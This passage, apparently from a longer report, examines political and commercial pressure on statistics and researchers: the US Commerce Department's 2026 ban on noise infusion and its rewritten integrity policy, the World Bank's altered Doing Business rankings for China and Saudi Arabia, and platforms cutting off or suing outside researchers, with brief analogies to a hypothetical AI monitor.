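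The government also stopped commissioning some figures. In September 2025 the Department of Agriculture ended its annual survey of how many households struggle to afford food, which the Census Bureau carried out. The department called the survey redundant, costly and politicized. Congress had just cut food assistance, and the survey would have measured some of the consequences. The rules on professional independence let the government decide whether to commission such a survey.

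The administration's 2026 budget request included $983 million for the once-a-decade census, up from $600 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for the Census Bureau*. It requested $73 million for the bureau's current demographic statistics, a cut of $40 million. Despite the requested increase for the census, the administration removed all tribal and rural sites from the 2026 census test, according to the League of Women Voters, which campaigns for a larger census budget.

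### How random noise protects respondents

Federal law bars the Census Bureau from publishing information that identifies a person, and leaving out names is not enough to prevent that. For example, one table might show 12 people with a disability in a small county, and another might show 11 among residents under 80. If the county has only one resident aged 80 or older, anyone who knows that person can work out that they have a disability. A computer can run thousands of such comparisons and match the results to voter lists or commercial data.

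Noise infusion adds small random changes to the data before publication. If the two tables show 13 and 10 instead, the difference no longer reveals anything certain about one resident. For the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, the bureau swapped some households with similar ones or with others nearby. For 2020 it adopted differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the published figures. The rule compares two datasets that differ only in one person's record. For every possible published result,

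P(result with one record) ≤ e^*ε* × P(result with the other record)

A smaller *ε* means more noise and more privacy. If an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a resident has a disability, the published figures can raise that to at most 73 percent with *ε* = 1, and to about 52 percent with *ε* = 0.1. In a common method for publishing a single count, the average error is 1/*ε*, which is one person with *ε* = 1 and ten with *ε* = 0.1.

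An error of one person matters more on a street of 12 than in a town of 50,000, where it hardly matters. The errors also partly cancel when users add areas together. If 100 counts are each off by one person on average, their total is typically off by about 11, not 100. The bureau added no noise to the 2020 state totals, which determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

### The order of 4 June 2026

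The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order signed by the secretary, bans noise infusion in everything published by two of the department's agencies, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. The agencies must now rely on coarsening, which means rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges, and may withhold a figure only as a last resort. Their directors and the department's general counsel must also evaluate together the law that applies to each product, which gives the department's lawyers a part in every release.

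The department wants the public to get figures that nobody has deliberately changed. Its spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. She did not respond to a request for examples. Many users had already feared that the noise added to 2020 census data would make it useless for drawing voting districts, and Alabama's Republican officials sued to stop it. The case was later dropped, and states drew their maps with the noisy data.

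Critics answer that the ban does not remove the conflict between detail and privacy. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families cites a Census Bureau simulation in which only 10 percent of the published data in one set of workforce statistics could still appear without noise. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a paper from the data users' association APDU, points out that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants. A school district there that needs the number of five-year-olds might get only the number of children under ten.

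Rounding a count can make it less accurate than adding noise does. Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average, while noise with *ε* = 1 changes it by about one. But every reader understands rounding and knows the largest error it can cause.

Some of the harm appeared within months. Results from the American Community Survey, the main source of local data on income, housing and health insurance, normally come out in mid-September, but on 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date open. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order. The bureau later scheduled the one-year figures for 29 October, about six weeks late. On 4 December it said it was working to release the five-year figures, which cover the smallest places, in January 2027.

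The order will affect the 2030 census more. Census officials pointed out that the last redistricting data without added noise were from 1980, according to *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026). Those data had no figures for the voting-age population and covered individual blocks only in some areas. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who introduced differential privacy at the bureau, expects most mapmakers to find the 2030 data unusable.

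### Who chose the method

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) calls the order a positive shift. In its account, the department developed the policy with the under secretary for economic affairs, while the bureau gave technical guidance. So the department made the decision, and did so without public comment. At a statisticians' conference in August, the bureau's leaders defended this by saying that how to balance accuracy, detail and privacy is a policy question. Several audience members replied that a minister may put accuracy first, but that experts should choose the technique.

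The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) gives the strongest argument for the department's position, which is that how much privacy to give up for accuracy is a question of values that elected governments should answer openly. Statisticians had been answering it by default when they chose how much noise to add to the data. A government may instead decide, on this argument, that published figures should never contain deliberate errors. The foundation takes no side on the order. It also warns that blanket rules on technical matters can leave needless gaps in the data or protect privacy poorly.

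That argument would justify a limit on the risk to respondents, or on the error in a published figure. The order goes further and rules out a whole family of methods for every product, including those where noise would give a smaller error than rounding. The department overruled the method its statisticians had planned to use in 2030. Prewitt's definition of interference also requires that someone sought a partisan advantage, which is less clear. The strongest evidence of that is a set of leaked plans for the 2030 census. According to Jarosz and colleagues, these use the order to justify dropping race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the form.

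An AI monitor would hold confidential data from companies and ministries, so it would also have to choose between publishing detail and protecting that data. A government that controlled the monitor's privacy rules could make it combine results until readers could not tell which ministry had delegated its decisions to AI.

### The report on noncitizen voting

On 18 August 2026 the Census Bureau published a report claiming that 24,000 noncitizens had voted illegally in the 2020 election. The report named no authors and described no methods, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics, which rejects the claim. NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* traced the report to a team with ties to a think tank that officials from Trump's first administration had founded. Robert Santos, who ran the bureau under President Biden, called it an external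 partisan document and said career experts had played no part. The department and the bureau did not respond to NPR's questions.

Even if the number were right, it would equal about 0.015 percent of the roughly 158 million votes cast. Errors in matching records could easily produce a number that large. Matching that wrongly labels one voter in 5,000 a noncitizen would create almost 32,000 false cases. Readers can't rule this out without knowing the method and its error rate.

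Officials apparently published a figure under the bureau's name without involving its experts, whereas interference with a release usually means withholding a figure. The bureau's regular statistics stayed the same, but readers had less reason to assume that its statisticians stood behind every report bearing its name.

### The integrity policy of 19 August

The next day the Commerce Department revised its scientific integrity policy without announcing the change. The new version, *Scientific Integrity* (2026), replaced one from the last days of the Biden administration in January 2025. NPR and Platypus Economics compared the two texts.

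| Subject | January 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political pressure | Findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes" | No such rule |
| Meaning of integrity | Includes protection from inappropriate influence | Professional practice, ethical behaviour, honesty, objectivity and transparency |
| Official in charge | A full-time career employee with scientific credentials | A senior employee who reports to the deputy secretary |
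| Disagreement | A formal way for scientists to record a differing opinion | No such procedure |
| Reporting | An annual public report on complaints and investigations | Confidential reports to the official in charge, twice a year |

The new policy keeps some protection. It applies to political appointees as well as scientists and prohibits falsification, which includes changing or omitting results so that the record becomes inaccurate. An appointee who ordered a statistician to change a GDP figure could therefore still violate it. Complaints about staff directly under the secretary or deputy secretary go to the department's inspector general. Platypus Economics goes too far in concluding that the White House may now suppress any number it dislikes.

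The rewritten rules have gaps when pressure leaves the data intact. An appointee who delays an accurate report until after an election has not fabricated or falsified anything. If a statistician complains, the official in charge, who answers to a political appointee, decides whether to investigate, picks the five committee members and makes the final determination. Without the annual report, the public may never learn of the complaint.

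Santos suspects that the department changed the policy to fit the voting report. The dates are consistent with this, but also with a slower process that began in May 2025, when Trump ordered agencies to rewrite their integrity policies. The Department of Commerce (2025) submitted its plan that August and presented the change as a way to restore trust in federal science after concerns about falsified data and politicization under earlier administrations.

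Trump's order also put agencies back under their January 2021 policies until they issued new ones, as the Department of the Interior noted when it issued its own. The 2025 wording therefore probably had no force for more than a year before the Commerce Department removed it.

Nobody has shown that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis falsified a regular statistic in this period, and the rule changes are not evidence that either did. The orders do not apply to the BLS, which is part of the Department of Labor and produces the figures for jobs and consumer prices.

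### The Trust Regulation and the next Congress

A stronger rule than the department's own policy remains in force. Congress passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act in 2018, and Trump signed it in January 2019. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, later used the act to issue a binding rule that statisticians call the Trust Regulation. It requires statistical agencies to produce data that are "impartial and free from undue influence" and to avoid even the appearance of such influence. According to Platypus Economics, it also gives the agencies authority over their methods and release dates, and bars their parent departments from editing statistical releases except in a few cases.

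The Commerce Department's June order yields to any conflicting law or regulation, and its August policy lists the 2018 act among the laws it leaves unchanged. As written, the ban on noise is hard to reconcile with an agency's authority over its own methods. The department can reply that it set a policy on accuracy and that the methods follow from it. The Data Foundation considers the legal boundary between policy and methods ambiguous.

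Enforcement is the weak point. The agencies' own leaders could object, but the Census Bureau's leaders have defended the ban. OMB could step in, but the same leaders said that OMB had repeatedly raised concerns about the use of noise. The remaining option is a lawsuit in federal court, where a plaintiff must show a concrete injury. That would be easier for a county that lost its data than for a reader who distrusts a report.

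Congress is the other possible check. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Department of Labor, had already pressed for a hearing on staff losses and vacancies (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, had questioned the evidence for the noise order and asked whether experts had been consulted (Brookings, *What's the noise?*). Both are now in line to lead their committees, which could subpoena the memos behind these decisions. A law to restore the deleted protections would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

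The bureau plans to show users a trial version of its new tables in mid-2027. A new president could revoke the noise order in January 2029, but the bureau would then have little more than a year to bring back the old system before the 2030 census.

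## World Bank: a business ranking changed under pressure

Unwelcome figures can be changed at an international organisation too, even though no single government can fire its staff or rewrite its rules by decree. From 2003 the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, published *Doing Business*, a regular comparison of how easy governments made it to run a company. On orders from inside the Bank, staff improperly changed the data for China in the 2018 edition, and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition.

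### What the ranking measured and why governments cared

By 2019 the ranking covered 190 countries. It used 41 indicators on ten topics, according to the World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), an internal audit. Some indicators counted the days needed to register a company or the hours spent on taxes. Others, such as an index from 0 to 12 of the legal rights of borrowers and lenders, graded the law itself. A team of about 60 staff and consultants sent questionnaires to experts in each country and turned the answers into scores.

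Each topic made up a tenth of a country's overall score, which ran from 0 to 100. The topic of getting credit had 20 possible points, 12 of them for legal rights. One extra point for legal rights therefore raised the overall score by

(1 / 20) × 100 × (1 / 10) = 0.5

Half a point could change a country's rank because many countries had almost the same score. A country could also improve its score and still fall in the ranking if countries with similar scores improved more, as happened to China in the draft of the 2018 edition.

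Politicians took the results seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. *From Doing Business to B-READY* notes that investors also used the index. Justin Sandefur, an economist at the Center for Global Development, said in Devex's *Data concerns reopen debate over World Bank Doing Business rankings* that the index drove policy conversations but did not necessarily reflect the consensus of the Bank's own experts.

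The Bank was also ranking its owners, the 189 governments that supply its capital and choose its board. Many of them borrow from it, and some pay it for advice.

### How China stayed at 78

In January 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had ordered the changes. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees for their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. They did not recheck the data, because the Bank's own reviewers had already done so.

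Starting in May 2017, Chinese officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, that their country's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms. Kim replied that the method might need an update but encouraged them to keep reforming. He said he gave the same answer to every country that complained. At the time, the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China was worried about how the Bank would recalculate members' ownership shares. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, told the investigators that the Bank would have been in "very deep trouble" if the capital campaign had missed its goals.

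At a dinner on 14 October 2017, a senior Chinese official told Georgieva that she was responsible for making sure the report acknowledged China's reforms. Machen and colleagues do not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct, since governments often had a legitimate interest in their rankings.

The finished report put China in 85th place, and a manager approved it for printing on 16 October. Kim's aides met the team's leaders the next day. The leaders said the Chinese data were accurate, but the aides told them to calculate how China would rank if they added Hong Kong, which ranked fifth as a separate economy. On 18 October Georgieva took charge of the matter. Within three days, Bank officials had considered three main ways to raise China's rank.

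| Proposal | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | China rises to 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai, not a weighted average | China's score rises, but so do those of comparable countries | The head of the research department said it would not work |
| Change individual Chinese data points | China rises to 78th | The Bank published it |

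The head of research suggested publishing the real numbers and explaining that China had made progress but its neighbours had done exceptionally well. Instead, a few team leaders looked for data that they could change with some justification and without affecting other countries. They found a Chinese law on secured loans that experts interpreted in different ways and that had no equivalent elsewhere. The team had decided not to give China full credit for this law, but the leaders now gave China more. They also changed figures for starting a business and paying taxes.

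These three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who was then advising Georgieva, approved them by email. The report came out on 31 October 2017.

The evidence of manipulation is that the leaders began with the rank they needed and then searched for data to change, even if an outside lawyer might have defended the new score for the loan law. Changing the data was also harder to detect than adding Hong Kong, which would have shown up in the published method. Few readers would have noticed three changes in a dataset with an average of about 2,600 data points per country.

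### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

The 2020 edition listed the countries that had improved most. In the August 2019 draft, Jordan came first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the research department, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. He sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, and the employee reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead, by increasing its legal rights index from 3 to 4 and reducing the figure for the time companies needed to comply with a new sales tax. Because the United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, the team adjusted its data too, but this did not affect its rank.

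Djankov said the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who thought a country with Jordan's economic problems could not credibly come first. Both denied suggesting the change. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the ranking measured. Djankov had publicly predicted in January 2019 that this advice would bring large gains, so first place for Saudi Arabia would have made him and the Bank's services look good.

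Most of the employees interviewed mentioned the conflict of interest in ranking countries while selling them advice. Machen and colleagues warn that it can look as if countries buy advice in exchange for a higher rank, although they do not show that Saudi Arabia made such a bargain. An AI monitor that ranked companies and also sold them help with their scores would face the same suspicion, even if it never changed a score.

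Djankov wanted a lower score for Azerbaijan. He suspected that its government had influenced the local experts who answered the questionnaires. This was reasonable to check, but the team's audit confirmed most of the reforms. He still ordered the team not to count reforms in three topics, which cut Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the list of top improvers. He also brought forward a change in how the ranking scored minority investor protection after learning that it would hurt Azerbaijan. The change also affected many other countries.

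Djankov defended both decisions. He justified not counting the reforms by citing an unwritten practice, the "Uzbekistan Protocol", which he said allowed the Bank to hold back suspect reforms. Others on the team did not recognise it as an established rule. Employees said the late change of method broke Bank policy, but nobody could produce a written rule against it. The investigators found no evidence that the president's office or the board took part in the 2020 changes.

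### How the staff came to report it

For more than two and a half years, nobody on the team reported the changes to China's data. Employees believed the order came from the top of the Bank and feared for their jobs. Djankov had also said at a team meeting that he had connections in the ethics office and would find out who complained. Consultants on short contracts had the most to lose, because some could stay in the United States only if the Bank renewed their contracts.

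Djankov left in April 2020, according to *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* by Paul Romer, the Bank's former chief economist. That month, after anonymous comments in a staff survey raised concerns about the data, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure, past or present. Eight employees did so in June. The auditors later interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had felt pressure to manipulate data, including the eight who had come forward in June, who all said they had manipulated it.

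The usual checks did not stop the irregular changes. Before publication, the team circulated the draft throughout the Bank and locked the data, but 11 users could unlock a country's figures without alerting managers or leaving a record. Across three editions, staff made 112 changes after the draft went out. Only nine lacked an adequate written explanation, and they were the same nine that employees later reported as irregular. Requiring staff to give a reason for every late change could therefore have exposed them.

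The Bank announced the irregularities in August 2020 and published corrections that December. China should have fallen to 85th, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten improvers, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

### Georgieva's denial and the IMF board's decision

Georgieva was managing director of the IMF when WilmerHale's findings came out in September 2021. In *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva on the Report on Investigation* (Georgieva, 2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. She had also denied asking Djankov to get involved. Djankov said he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his questions about China's rank for an instruction to raise it.

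The economist Joseph Stiglitz called the investigation a hatchet job. He cited Shanta Devarajan, the head of research in 2017, who said nobody had pressed him to change the results. Georgieva's lawyer complained that the investigators had led Georgieva to believe she was a witness, when they were also examining her conduct. The investigators' firm replied that it had followed the Bank's rules.

Emails and building records contradict Djankov's account. They show that he approved the changes and was in Washington when he claimed to have been mostly in London. Georgieva received an email on 19 October 2017 about ways to recast the data, which supports the finding that she took part in the search for a higher rank. But the investigators cite no document in which she orders the three changes. They also had to guess at some motives, such as why she went to a manager's home to collect a copy of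 the report. The Bank had wiped phones when employees left or changed devices, so any messages on them were lost.

The IMF's board held eight meetings on the affair, according to MercoPress' *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina* (2021). On 11 October 2021 it kept Georgieva in office. The board said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (2021). Its decision concerned only Georgieva and did not change the Bank's corrections to the ranking.

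The governments represented on the IMF's board had their own interests in the outcome. France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom, China and Russia backed the managing director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank’s Doing Business Report*. China had gained from the altered ranking, and European governments traditionally choose the IMF's head. The United States was more reserved. The US Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen’s Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021) described the issues as serious, but Yellen saw no basis for a change of leadership without more direct evidence.

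### Why the Bank ended the ranking

In December 2020 the Bank still planned to publish the next edition of *Doing Business* with corrected data (World Bank, 2020). It ended the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. It explained that trust in its research was vital (World Bank, 2021).

In 2013 an independent panel advised the Bank to drop the overall ranking, and the Bank refused. In March 2021 more than 350 civil society groups, trade unions and academics asked the board to end the report, partly because they doubted its method and choice of data. Better protection against pressure would not have answered those doubts.

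### B-READY's safeguards and the evidence so far

The successor, Business Ready (B-READY), first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies, with 1,200 indicators for each. According to the World Bank's *Implementation Gaps Hinder Business Climate in 50 Economies* (2024), the Bank now publishes the raw data, scores and calculations, along with tools for repeating the calculations. B-READY scores regulation, public services and efficiency separately, so governments have no single rank to dispute, although the press still reported which countries came first in each category (The Edge Malaysia, 2024).

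Written rules now cover contacts with governments. In meetings on a particular topic, officials may discuss methods and ask about data, but staff may not change data, and the team shares the schedule of its meetings with individual governments (World Bank). Only the experts who fill in a questionnaire can change their answers, according to the World Bank's *Subnational Business Ready (B-READY) Manual and Guide* (2025), which compares the global report with a version for individual cities. That rule targets the kind of change that team leaders made to China's data in 2017.

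The best evidence that the new system works is a check of its calculations. San Martin and Huryol (2025), in *B-READY 2025*, ran the second edition's code on a new computer and reproduced every result. But they did this check for the Bank, and they used some data that outsiders can obtain only with approval. Rerunning the calculations would not have exposed the changes of 2017, just as it would not expose false prices in a price index. Outsiders need the original answers to catch such changes.

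Experts could also be pressured before they answer, as Djankov suspected in Azerbaijan. B-READY gives governments a formal role in checking the results. Experts they nominate answer the same questionnaires, and the team uses their answers to validate those from the private sector. This can correct mistakes, but it also lets a government challenge a score it dislikes.

Some of the old conflict of interest remains too. The Bank produces the city reports when client governments request them, and staff may move between that work and the global report with their managers' consent. The Bretton Woods Project's *B-Ready for more ill-founded private-sector solutions* (2023) criticised the Bank for ignoring calls for an independent evaluation.

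The 2025 edition of B-READY, its second, covered 101 economies. The Bank planned a fuller edition for 2026 but had not published it by the end of November 2026. There is no public record yet of a powerful member demanding a better score and B-READY's staff refusing, so the rules on outside pressure remain largely untested.

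## Social media: outside researchers who lost their data or were sued

Outsiders who study social media have less protection than the staff of a statistical office. In most countries they have no legal right to the data they need, and the companies they study hold nearly all of it. A company that dislikes their findings can cut off their access. Facebook (now Meta) disabled a group of researchers' accounts in 2021 and closed a widely used research tool in 2024. X (formerly Twitter) ended free data access for academics in 2023 and sued a group that had criticised it.

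### The NYU Ad Observatory

In 2021, Facebook's public archive of political ads named the buyer of each ad but revealed little about how the buyer had chosen the audience. It also left out political ads that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had identified as political. Researchers at New York University (NYU) set up the Ad Observatory to fill these gaps. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Disables Accounts Tied to NYU Research Project* (2021), they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the political ads Facebook showed them. The extension also copied Facebook's explanation of why the volunteer was seeing each ad.

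The volunteers were not a random sample, so the project could not estimate what share of all users saw an ad. But a single campaign ad that appeared in a volunteer's browser and was missing from the archive proved that the archive was incomplete.

Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the researchers' personal accounts and cut off their access to its APIs, the interfaces through which programs request data. Facebook said in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021) that the project broke its terms by scraping, or copying data by software without permission. It also said it was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

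Facebook had reason to be cautious. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data that an academic's app had collected on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never installed the app. The FTC's order came with a $5 billion penalty for privacy failures. Facebook said the NYU extension also collected data on people who had not installed it. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the researchers replied that these people were advertisers whose ads were already public.

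The evidence favours the researchers. Vincent (2021), in *Facebook’s ban of third-party researchers ‘deeply concerning’*, reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had audited the project for privacy and called Facebook's justification "wrong". The FTC then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook could still enforce its own terms but could no longer suggest that the FTC had required the ban.

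The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' browsers. But the team lost automated access to the ad archive, which it needed for comparison, and to CrowdTangle, another source of data on Facebook.

### The closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle counted the likes, comments, shares and other reactions on public posts. Facebook bought it in 2016, and newsrooms and researchers used it to see which stories and rumours were spreading. In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, began using it to publish daily lists of the links with the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often topped them.

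Facebook objected that reactions do not measure how many people see a post. Suppose a million people see a news report and 1 percent react, while 200,000 people see an angry commentary and 8 percent react. CrowdTangle would count 10,000 reactions to the report and 16,000 to the commentary, so the commentary would rank above the report even though five times as many people saw the report.

The objection was sound, but only Facebook had the figures on views. In August 2021 the company began publishing a quarterly report on the most viewed posts. *The New York Times* then revealed that Facebook had held back an earlier edition, in which the most viewed link was an article about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination. Facebook released that edition and said it had delayed publication to make fixes. The figures in it may have been accurate, but the public saw them only because someone had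 told the newspaper about the report.

Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and closed the tool to new users, according to Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API*. Meta shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta said it wanted to focus its resources on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which would meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards. heise online's *Final end* reports that many institutions had asked Meta to wait until early 2025.

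The replacement improved on the old tool by including view counts. The Washington Times (2024) reported that on Facebook it covered pages, groups and events, as well as public profiles that were verified or had at least 25,000 followers. But it admitted fewer users, because applicants had to belong to a university or a research non-profit, which excluded most news organisations. An institute at the University of Michigan, rather than Meta, reviewed the applications. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, said the improvements "hardly fill the gaping hole", according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024).

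No document has shown that Meta closed CrowdTangle to hide anything, and a company may retire a free product that costs money to run. But the closure meant that journalists could no longer look up rumours they wanted to follow during the election campaign. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to give researchers the adequate access to public data that EU law requires.

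### X's prices and its lawsuit

Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study, because approved academics could download up to 10 million posts a month for free. X withdrew that access in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company (Boutopoulou 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Musk said scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion were abusing the free interface. Large-scale access then started at about $42,000 a month, more than most research grants could cover. X made no general exception for universities, though it was losing money and had reason to charge companies that profited from its data.

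The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, continued to publish reports about X. In June 2023 it said its staff had reported 100 hateful posts by paying subscribers, and 99 were still online four days later. The test measured only how the company handled those complaints, and could not show how common hate was on X because the staff had picked the posts.

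X sued CCDH the following month, accusing it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X sued for breach of contract, because CCDH had scraped posts in violation of X's terms. It also invoked a law against computer hacking, as Nayar explains for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that backed CCDH in court. Although X publicly called CCDH's claims false, it did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to prove they were.

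A federal judge in California dismissed X's suit against CCDH in March 2024 and wrote that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. Smaller groups might not be able to afford a similar defence. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, scholars reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 studies of X. The respondents were self-selected, and the loss of data access explains part of the total, so the survey cannot isolate the effect of the lawsuit.

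The contract claim matters most for other monitors, because anyone who collects data from a website may be breaking its terms, whether or not the resulting figures are correct. Alberto Cavallo used the same technique on supermarket websites to build his price index, the cheapest independent check in Argentina.

### The charge of censorship and the end of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Politicians put pressure on the same researchers. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, helped run the Election Integrity Partnership during the 2020 US election. The partnership's analysts tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. State and local election officials could also send posts to the partnership.

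Republican critics saw this as censorship by proxy. They argued that because the US Constitution bars the government from suppressing lawful speech, officials passed posts to friendly academics, who asked companies to remove them. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Observatory on the theory that its research was "the censorship of disfavored speech". This account comes from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a ruling in a later case about visas. Private plaintiffs also sued the researchers.

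The critics were right that the project did more than measure, since it also reported links to the platforms. By its own count, the platforms labelled, blocked or removed 35 percent of those links, including 13 percent that they removed. They left about two thirds alone, which weakens the claim of coercion. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the federal government. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown that officials' pressure caused the platforms to restrict their posts, and it did not decide when such pressure would be illegal.

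The Observatory lost its funding and leaders and wound down in 2024. The district court attributes this to the congressional inquiry, document demands and lawsuits. Stanford denied at the time that outside pressure had closed the programme and said its founding grants were running out. Both explanations can be true, because lawsuits and subpoenas make a programme harder to fund.

An AI monitor that also asked companies to withdraw particular products would invite the same charge. Critics could cite those requests as a reason to distrust its measurements.

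### The visa bans of December 2025

In May 2025 the State Department announced visa restrictions for foreign officials who censor speech in the United States. It later applied the policy to researchers and campaigners. On 23 December, Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans who, in his words, had "led organized efforts to coerce American platforms". They were:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk of penalties under EU law
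- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites by their risk of spreading disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that helps targets of online abuse

The coercion argument fits Breton best, because he held public office and his letter threatened legal penalties. The other four could publish findings, lobby and help people bring complaints, but advertisers and platforms were free to ignore them. Critics answer that governments supported some of this work. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuit Challenging Biden State Department’s Alleged Social Media Censorship* describes a suit alleging that the previous administration funded and promoted tools that companies could use to demote or demonetise lawful speech. The settlement ended the suit without a verdict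 on the allegation.

The action against Ahmed also had a commercial background. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, and Rubio called the fine an attack on all American platforms. According to the US District Court, an under secretary responded with a memo recommending that Rubio find two permanent US residents, including Ahmed, deportable. Ahmed's organisation, CCDH, had by then been in a legal fight with X for more than two years.

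The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, challenged the policy in court. It said some noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public, and it suspended its in-person events in the United States. According to Law360's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury that entitled it to sue. On 14 July 2026 the judge suspended the policy because it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising a viewpoint.

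On 8 September 2026 another federal judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's own suit against his deportation (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). Preska wrote that he "very well may have valid causes of action" but that a recent appeals court ruling left her without jurisdiction. She kept the order against his detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate asked her to extend the order, according to its *We will not be silenced* (2026).

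### Who can demand data under Article 40

The EU has tried to make sharing data with researchers a legal duty rather than leave it to companies' goodwill. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special obligations on online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to obtain data from these services.

| | Public data | Vetted access |
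|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Material that anyone can see on the service | Internal data, such as how a recommendation system ranks posts |
| Who may ask | Researchers, including those at non-profit groups | Researchers whom a regulator has approved for a particular project |
| Who handles the request | The company | The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base |

In both cases the research must concern systemic risks in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, human rights or public health (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A study of how a platform affects its users' free time might not qualify.

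Applicants for vetted access must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Their request must be proportionate and serve research on systemic risks, and they must promise to publish their results free of charge. They do not have to live in the EU.

Once the regulator approves a project, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. The regulator decides, so a company cannot block the request simply by calling its ranking formula a secret.

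Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold. The European Commission's detailed rules let researchers ask for data missing from these catalogues, so a company can't hide a dataset by leaving it out.

Most of the largest US platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, makes many of the decisions about researchers' access to data. It can also withdraw access if researchers no longer meet the conditions, according to a legal guide on Mondaq. Ireland depends heavily on corporate tax from US technology companies, which gives its government a reason to keep them satisfied. Nobody has shown that this has affected a decision on data access.

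### Requests and fines in 2025 and 2026

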